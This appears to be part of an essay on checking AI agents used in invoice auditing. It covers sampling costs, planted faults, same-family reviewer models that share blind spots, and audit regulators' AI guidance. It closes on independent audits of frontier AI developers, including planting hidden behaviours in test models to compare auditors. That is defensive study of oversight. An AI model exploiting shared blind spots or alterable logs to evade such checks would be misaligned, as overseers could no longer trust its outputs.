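Whether an error can be reversed affects both how much a check is worth and when it should happen. An overpayment to a regular supplier may come back as a credit on the next bill. If suppliers return 80% of the money unprompted, a $5,000 overpayment costs the company about $1,000, plus some delay. In that case, the second stage in the table is still worthwhile, but the third is not.

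A payment to a fraudster who changed the payee's bank details is much harder to recover. A check at the end of the month may prevent a repeat, but it probably won't get the money back. The company should hold invoices with changed bank details until somebody has confirmed the change, but it can often pay ordinary invoices first and check them later. If it held every invoice the second agent flagged, nearly 1,000 sound payments a month would be late.

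### What a measurement is worth

Checking a random sample of 300 cleared invoices costs $3,000 and will usually find nothing to fix, but it can show that the agent has got worse. In the earlier example, it had a 76% chance of detecting within a month an update that raised the number of missed faults from 50 to 450. If each missed fault costs $1,000, preventing the extra 400 for one month saves $400,000.

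With a 1% chance of such an update each month, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.76 × $400,000, or about $3,040, which just covers the cost of the sample. The true value is probably higher, because an undetected problem could easily last longer than a month, though false alarms would take up some staff time. If each fault cost only $100, the chance of a bad update would have to be about 10% for the sample to pay for itself.

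Planted faults, if they are realistic, are a cheaper way to measure how well the agent detects rare types of fault. If each case takes half an hour to prepare, 60 faulty and 60 clean cases cost $3,600. Observing 60 real faults would take about 6,000 random matches and cost $60,000.

A small test can also help the company choose a second agent. Suppose it has collected 20 real faults that the first agent missed, from suppliers' refunds and earlier samples. A same-family agent that catches 10% of such faults would find two of them on average, and a less correlated agent that catches 50% would find ten. If the company buys an agent only when it finds at least six, it would accept the worse agent about 1% of the time and reject the better one about 2% of the time. The better agent would catch 20 more faults a month than the worse one, and the test needs almost no human work once the company has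 the 20 cases.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Official guidance generally calls for checks in proportion to risk and leaves much of the detail to auditors' judgment. *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit*, a July 2026 staff document from India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), calls on firms to validate and review a tool according to the risk it poses to audit quality. For example, an agentic tool that selects and tests samples needs more validation than a translation aid.

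The more an audit opinion depends on an individual output, the better the auditor must understand and document that output. Even a low-risk tool can therefore produce an output that needs close attention.

NFRA also tells auditors not to accept a tool's classification of items as "low risk" without periodically testing it. For the invoice company, this means sampling the cleared invoices. NFRA wants firms to validate a tool again after a material change, such as a model update, and warns them not to let efficiency gains reduce the time for review. The document isn't binding and doesn't specify a sample size or an acceptable miss rate.

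In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how the six largest UK firms certify automated tools. Tiwari (2025), in *Financial Reporting Dossier*, reports that most had well-established processes for certifying tools before use, though some processes were less mature and lacked documented policies. After deployment, none of the firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality, and Ghanem and Al-Bander add that five of the six had no indicators for it.

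The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) says that the audit file must document AI tools but need not contain everything the firm knows about their development and operation. Firms can keep some of that information centrally, which avoids duplication, but someone who reads only the audit file may not find the test results they need to judge the agent.

The FRC followed this in March 2026 with guidance on generative and agentic AI, which *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. Under the guidance, the amount of human review depends on the risk that remains after design, testing and staff training. A tool that consistently does well in tests may need less review than one with frequent errors. Firms may also release a tool to a few teams first, and these teams often carry out the usual procedures in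 full alongside it, as KPMG did in its trial.

The guidance places more confidence in automated reviewers than the evidence on correlated errors justifies. It suggests having one language model review another's work, and says that even the same model can provide meaningful review with different instructions. That may be true for some errors, but different instructions won't help much if both reviews start from the same misread amount. A firm should find out how many of the first agent's misses the reviewer catches before it cuts back on human review.

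The FRC also says it may be impossible to compare quantitatively how persuasive AI and traditional procedures are, for instance when an AI tool gives less conclusive results about every item in a population. This caution is fair for judgments such as whether a company can stay in business. For invoice matching, however, random samples and planted faults make it possible to measure both approaches.

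The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, issued a practice aid in October 2026. One part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other covers auditors' own use, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). The partner in charge of an audit is responsible for understanding the AI tools, confirming that the firm has approved them and ensuring that staff use them correctly. Auditors remain responsible for supervision, review and the audit opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of American listed companies, also stressed human supervision of generative AI in a 2024 staff update, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander.

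Keeping a person responsible gives them a reason to look for errors. But even a conscientious audit partner won't find misread scans by reading a log, so supervision rules work better when they also specify which records the supervisor should open.

In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed revisions to three of its international auditing standards, which cover audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the proposals strengthen requirements for the relevance and reliability of information used as evidence, but avoid rules for particular technologies. IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* set 15 December 2026 as the deadline for comments.

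In November, the board published the first of four guides on AI-enabled tools. It explains what counts as such a tool and how firms can assess the risks, but adds no requirements. IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* schedules the last guide, on how to monitor tools after deployment, for July or August 2027. Firms will therefore wait longest for guidance on monitoring, where the FRC found that the largest British firms had done little.

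Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that several existing rules define independence mainly by who controls or pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but not shared models or alterable logs. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools does not cover them either. The UK government's September 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector suggests testing by people independent of the project team. A team could record such testing and lower its risk score even if the testers used the same model family and the operator could rewrite the logs.

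Publishing three grades would take little effort and would reveal such gaps. A reader would usually learn more from a measured miss rate, but few audits have one, and where one exists, the grades can help the reader judge how far to trust it.

### Graded assurance for frontier AI developers

Similar questions about who checks a company's claims arise for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) covers rigorous third-party assessment of their safety and security practices. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite it among proposals to prevent auditor capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the company it examines. In their view, this work grades independence only partly and doesn't address components that the auditor and developer share, or whether evidence can withstand tampering. They had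 some reason to emphasise these gaps because they were explaining what their own protocol adds.

The three axes reveal a weakness that a contract with an outside auditor could hide. Suppose a developer pays an independent firm to audit its safety tests, but the firm uses the developer's own model to read the results and relies on logs the developer controls. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0.

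For safety-critical systems, Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest minimum grades of 3 for control, 2 for components and 3 for evidence, but they acknowledge that almost no auditors reach grade 3 for control. In their model, an audit that just met these minimums would reveal 50.9% of faults in the worst case, slightly less than the internal team with better technology in the table above. They therefore treat the minimums as placeholders until someone measures how well such audits work.

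The cost comparison also changes, because a serious fault in a frontier model could cause enormous losses. For example, if an audit costs $5 million and adds 50 percentage points to the chance of catching a fault that would cause $10 billion of damage, it is worth its cost when the chance of such a fault is above 0.1%. If the auditor shares the developer's blind spots and adds only 10 points, the chance has to be above 0.5%.

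If the developer would bear only 1% of the damage, the better audit saves it money only when the chance of a fault is above 10%. An audit can therefore be worth its cost to the public but not to the company that commissions it. This is a good reason to let a regulator or insurer help decide how much auditing to require. Financial audit has a similar problem, because the audited company pays the fee while investors bear much of the loss from a bad audit.

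Nobody can estimate how likely such a fault is, or how much harm it would do, nearly as well as the invoice company can estimate its losses. A developer doesn't have 49,000 similar items to sample, and some harms may be irreversible. Researchers can still plant hidden behaviours in test models, as in the AuditBench study, and compare how many each auditor finds. If two audits cost the same and one finds five times as many of the important faults, it is the better choice whatever the size of the loss.
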